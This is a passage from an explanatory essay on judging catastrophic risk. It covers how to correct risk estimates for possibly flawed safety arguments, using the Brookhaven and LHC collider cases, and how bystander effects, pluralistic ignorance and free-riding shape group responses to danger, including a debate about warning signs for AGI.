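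The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management is a similar example from finance. Its founders included two Nobel prizewinners, and it borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own. Its model gave a negligible probability to the market conditions of 1998, in which the fund began losing $100 million a day. The founders later called those conditions a "10-sigma event", which on an ordinary bell curve has a chance of less than 1 in 10^23, so it is far more likely that the model was wrong.

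Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical research suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They consider this a minimum, since many papers with serious flaws are not retracted. But a safety report on a particle collider may be checked much more carefully than an ordinary medical paper, and a paper with a serious mistake can still reach the right conclusion.

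Both possibilities came up with the Brookhaven collider that Posner analysed. One influential paper argued that the chance of creating dangerous strange matter was less than 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, there was a 0.3% chance of at least one. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that it was wrong to treat the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. They corrected for this and concluded that the yearly risk was below one in a trillion, so the flaw they found was no reason to think the collider was dangerous. If Thomas is right that survival does count as evidence, it may not have been a flaw.

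A second argument can reduce the danger from flaws in the first. Suppose each argument independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, the flaws add only one in a billion to the total risk. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could create dangerous black holes used three arguments of this kind. They argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any that survived and became neutral would grow too slowly to matter.

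Several arguments for the same conclusion give less protection against error if they share an assumption. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin argued from several calculations that the Earth could not be more than about 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculations all assumed that physicists already knew about every important source of heat, but nobody had yet discovered radioactivity or nuclear fusion.

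### Guessing the chance of a flaw

One objection to this method is that the last two numbers are guesses. Suppose people agree only that the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and that the risk if there is one is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100. The extra risk could then be anything from 1 in 10 trillion, which barely changes the report's figure of 1 in a billion, to 1 in 10,000, which makes the total about 100,000 times as large.

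Ord and colleagues admit that both numbers are very hard to estimate, especially the risk if the argument is flawed, but say that rough figures can still be useful. They illustrate this by asking what someone would have to believe to accept the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone who claims it is that low should give a substantive reason.

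Someone who leaves out the two numbers and accepts the report's estimate of one in a billion is still guessing, because they are assuming either that the argument is almost certainly sound or that the danger would be tiny even if it weren't. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that risk managers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgments.

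If a safety argument is flawed, we are left with roughly the estimate we would have made without it. Dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, so the risk would be negligible even if a proof that it was safe contained an error. Ord and colleagues add that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. But making a virus more contagious could kill people in an obvious way. If the argument that the virus can't escape from the laboratory is wrong, it would be very hard to defend putting the risk of disaster at one in a billion.

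The method also applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, the remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The people who run an experiment may not be the best judges of how likely their argument for its safety is to be wrong. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes a risk model that put the chance of the Brookhaven collider creating a dangerous particle at no more than 1 in 10,000. A report commissioned by the laboratory called this "a comfortable margin of error", though its authors later changed the limit to 1 in 100,000. Both figures are upper limits, so the true risk may have been far smaller. But American regulators often consider acting when a private company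 creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Johnson argues that courts should be able to review such decisions because government agencies are likely to misjudge the risks of their own research.

Predictions of doom need the same correction. Suppose someone has a detailed argument that gives humanity a 99% chance of extinction. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 5%, the total is:

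(0.99 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 80%

That is still a terrible risk, but it makes survival about twenty times as likely as the argument on its own would suggest.

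## Waiting for other people to react

Few people work out the probability of a catastrophe for themselves. Checking whether anyone else seems worried is much easier, and often sensible. A nervous passenger who knows nothing about aircraft can learn something from a relaxed flight attendant. But when everyone relies on everyone else, a whole group can ignore a real danger.

Psychologists usually explain this with two mechanisms. In diffusion of responsibility, people know that something is wrong but leave it to someone else. Twenty drivers may pass a fallen tree, each assuming that another driver has already reported it. In pluralistic ignorance, people misjudge what the others privately think. Students who are all lost in a lecture may each see that nobody is asking questions and conclude that everyone else understands. In an emergency, people who aren't sure whether anything is wrong may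 take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is.

### Smoke and a seizure

*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). When a student sat with two actors who deliberately ignored the smoke, 10% of the students reported it.

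If three people each have a 75% chance of reporting smoke and don't influence each other, the chance that at least one will report it is 98%. The groups reported it far less often, although eight groups is a small sample. Selfishness is a poor explanation, because a fire would have endangered the students themselves. Those who stayed apparently told the researchers they had thought it probably wasn't smoke.

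The students in that experiment could see each other. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) removed this influence by putting each student in a separate room to talk to others over an intercom. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a severe seizure. Some students believed that they alone could hear it. The rest believed that one or four others could too, but had no way of finding out what those others were doing.

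| Other witnesses | Students | Responded before the voice was cut off | Chance that at least one witness would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| 1 | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| 4 | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column combines the witnesses' separate chances the way yearly risks add up over a century. Darley and Latané also used this method.

Each student was much less likely to respond when they thought there were more witnesses. The victim's chance of getting help hardly changed, but help would have come later. After 45 seconds, about half of the students who thought they were alone had responded, but none of those who thought there were four others had. Diffusion of responsibility seems to have delayed help in this experiment, while the students who could watch each other in the smoky room often did nothing.

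The students who didn't respond were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students who believed there were other witnesses said this had made no difference to them, but the results contradict that.

### How often people help

The murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 prompted the seizure study. Newspapers reported that 38 people had watched the attack and done nothing, an account that later research has questioned. The experiments have held up better than that account, but the effect is smaller than the famous figures suggest.

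*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, people in company were about a third of a standard deviation less helpful than people alone. Roughly 60% of the time, a randomly chosen person who was alone would be more helpful than a randomly chosen person in company. The effect was weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. The 10% figure from the smoke study is therefore a poor guide to how real crowds behave. Real bystanders often try to look calm too, but nobody has told them to ignore the danger, and any of them may react.

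The effect was also weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer and others, which the British Psychological Society summarised, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with someone else did. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, so they have less need to look to others for an explanation.

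*Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and the odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

This finding is consistent with the experiments, because it measures whether anyone helped, not how likely each person was to help. The average conflict had about 16 bystanders, of whom fewer than four intervened. Philpot and colleagues also counted a calming gesture as intervention, and counted friends of the people fighting as bystanders. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* adds that many of the cameras were near bars and nightclubs, where alcohol may have made people bolder.

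People's willingness to help may not match how serious they think an emergency is or how responsible they feel. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, about 1,550 people in Spain read about a man attacking his partner. Those who read that there were other witnesses thought the attack slightly less serious and felt slightly less responsible, as the two mechanisms would predict. But they were not significantly less willing to help her or call the police.

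### From a room to the world

In 2017, Yudkowsky applied the smoke study to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but people leave when they hear one because they know nobody will think them foolish. He expected no equivalent signal for AI, so people who waited until it was socially safe to worry would wait too long.

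Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed that people act less on risks when others are watching, but disputed that they do nothing until an alarm goes off. She thought people normally respond to danger as evidence and arguments build up, helped by a few who speak up early despite the embarrassment. She also doubted that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a woman sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. The video and some anecdotes show that an alarm isn't always enough, but not how often people ignore one.

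A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck* argued that if people responded to dangers in advance, the Challenger accident, Chernobyl and a COVID-19 pandemic on the scale we saw would not have happened. These cases are weaker evidence than they look, partly because engineers did speak up the night before the Challenger launch and managers overruled them. A list of disasters also leaves out every danger that people dealt with in time. Still, Grace could be right about how people usually respond, and their response could still be too slow for a danger that allows only one attempt.

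People have years to discuss most global dangers, while the students in the laboratory had minutes, but time alone doesn't end pluralistic ignorance. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises surveys that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller ran at Princeton and published in 1993, in which students felt less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought the average student did. The students lived alongside each other and had plenty of chances to find out what others thought. According to *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022), Prentice and Miller questioned students in September and again in December, and the men tended to become more comfortable with heavy drinking in between. If the same happened with a global danger, people who were privately worried might stop worrying because they wrongly thought nobody else was worried.

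Preventing a global catastrophe can also take many more people. One person can report smoke or pull two fighters apart. Among eight billion people, somebody will raise the alarm about almost any danger, real or imaginary, but one person can't build vaccine factories or negotiate a treaty. The high rate of intervention in street fights is therefore less reassuring than it seems. People's good response to obvious danger doesn't help much either. An engineered virus could be far deadlier than any street attacker, but like the smoke, it is not an obvious danger, because there is nothing to see until someone releases it.

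### When other people's calm is good evidence

Someone who hears about a danger to humanity may reason like this:

1. If the danger were real, more people would be doing something about it.
2. Hardly anyone is doing anything.
3. Therefore, the danger probably isn't real.

Other people's lack of alarm can be good evidence that there is no danger. Astronomers search the sky for asteroids and publish what they find, and other astronomers check their calculations. If none of them expects a large asteroid to hit the Earth next year, the rest of us can stop worrying about it, because they have looked and would have told us.

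The first premise fails when people haven't looked into the danger. Most people, for example, have never investigated whether a laboratory could make a virus that kills everyone. They would be equally calm whether or not it could, so their calm is no evidence either way.

Calm is also much weaker evidence when people get it from each other. Suppose a biologist who investigates a danger will speak out 60% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. Her silence is then 40% likely if the danger is real and 90% likely if it isn't, so by Bayes's rule it divides the odds of danger by 2.25. Someone who starts with even odds and sees ten silent biologists should conclude:

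| What the ten biologists did | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| All ten investigated separately | 0.03% |
| One investigated and nine followed her | 31% |
| None investigated | 50% |

To tell these cases apart, an observer who sees ten calm biologists has to find out how many of them examined the evidence before they knew what their colleagues thought. Even in the first case, he is assuming that they didn't all rely on the same mistaken theory.

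Someone reassured by other people's silence should ask whether those people would have said anything if they were worried. Some may have kept quiet to protect their careers, denied the danger to themselves or decided that nothing could be done. Silence is weaker evidence of safety when worried people are unlikely to speak.

Alarm spreads in the same way. Suppose one biologist investigates and speaks out, and her warning multiplies the odds of danger by six. If nine others repeat it without checking it, the odds should not change further. Treating all ten warnings as independent would multiply the odds by about 60 million. A petition with a thousand signatures may therefore contain very little evidence beyond what persuaded the first few signers.

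### Leaving the cost to others

Some people understand the danger but still do nothing. A free-rider benefits from a precaution but leaves others to pay for it. Suppose a system for detecting new epidemics would cost one country $1 billion, save that country $200 million and save the rest of the world $5 billion. A government that cares only about its own citizens will refuse to build it, perhaps selfishly, even if it has judged the danger correctly.

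Free-riding can look very much like the bystander effect. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a case in which n people see a problem that any one of them could solve. Helping costs c, and everyone gains b if at least one person helps. Let q be the chance that any one person does nothing. People will be willing to leave it to chance when the cost of helping equals what they would expect to lose by not helping:

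c = b × q^(n − 1)

If helping costs a tenth of what it gains, the results are:

| Witnesses | Chance that each one helps | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

Each person becomes less likely to help as the group grows, even when nobody has misjudged anything, so a fall in helping is not enough to show an error. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) describes diffusion of responsibility as a rational division of obligation among witnesses. That diffusion becomes a mistake when people overestimate the chance that someone else will act.

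The smoke study is much harder to explain this way. For five groups in eight to do nothing, the trouble of reporting the smoke would have to be nearly three quarters as great for each student as the benefit of reporting it. Reporting it took only a short walk down a corridor, so this is hard to believe unless the students dreaded looking foolish almost as much as they feared a fire.

### Which remedy suits which case

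One way to separate the three explanations is to tell people that nobody else has acted:

| Why someone does nothing | Response to learning that nobody has acted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Expects others to act | Has a reason to act | Give the job to a particular person |
| Takes others' calm as a sign of safety | Feels safer still | Reveal what people privately think |
| Wants others to pay for a shared effort | Still refuses, if the effort costs more than it returns to him | Change what he gains or loses |

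A campaign that complains about how few people care could therefore motivate the first person, reassure the second and make no difference to the third.

Someone who collapses in a crowd can overcome diffusion of responsibility by pointing at one person and asking him to call an ambulance. Governments can similarly make one agency responsible for a danger, as the United States did when NASA opened an asteroid defence office in 2016. But everyone else may then relax too much. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they noticed someone more competent nearby. In the seizure study, believing that another witness had medical experience made no detectable difference, but that group had only five students. Leaving a danger to experts is reasonable if they have the money and authority to deal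 with it, and outsiders can check whether they do.

Pluralistic ignorance needs a different approach. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) points out that it can't occur where people can readily observe each other's thoughts and feelings. A committee can get closer to this by having its members write down their estimates before anyone speaks. The answers may show that most members were worried and hiding it, or that each had looked into the danger and really was calm, in which case their calm is some evidence that the danger is low.

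People also find it easier to act on a warning that doesn't depend on their own judgment. Grace gives the example of a hypochondriac who can point to a reading from a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen. A health ministry could decide in advance to restrict travel if a new virus turns up in the sewage of three cities. The official who gives the order would be following a rule and have less reason to fear looking panicky.

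Neither remedy would persuade the government that refused to build the epidemic detection system, because it already knows the danger is real and that nobody else will build the system. But the rest of the world would gain $5 billion from the system, so other countries could pay that government $900 million towards the cost and everyone would be better off.
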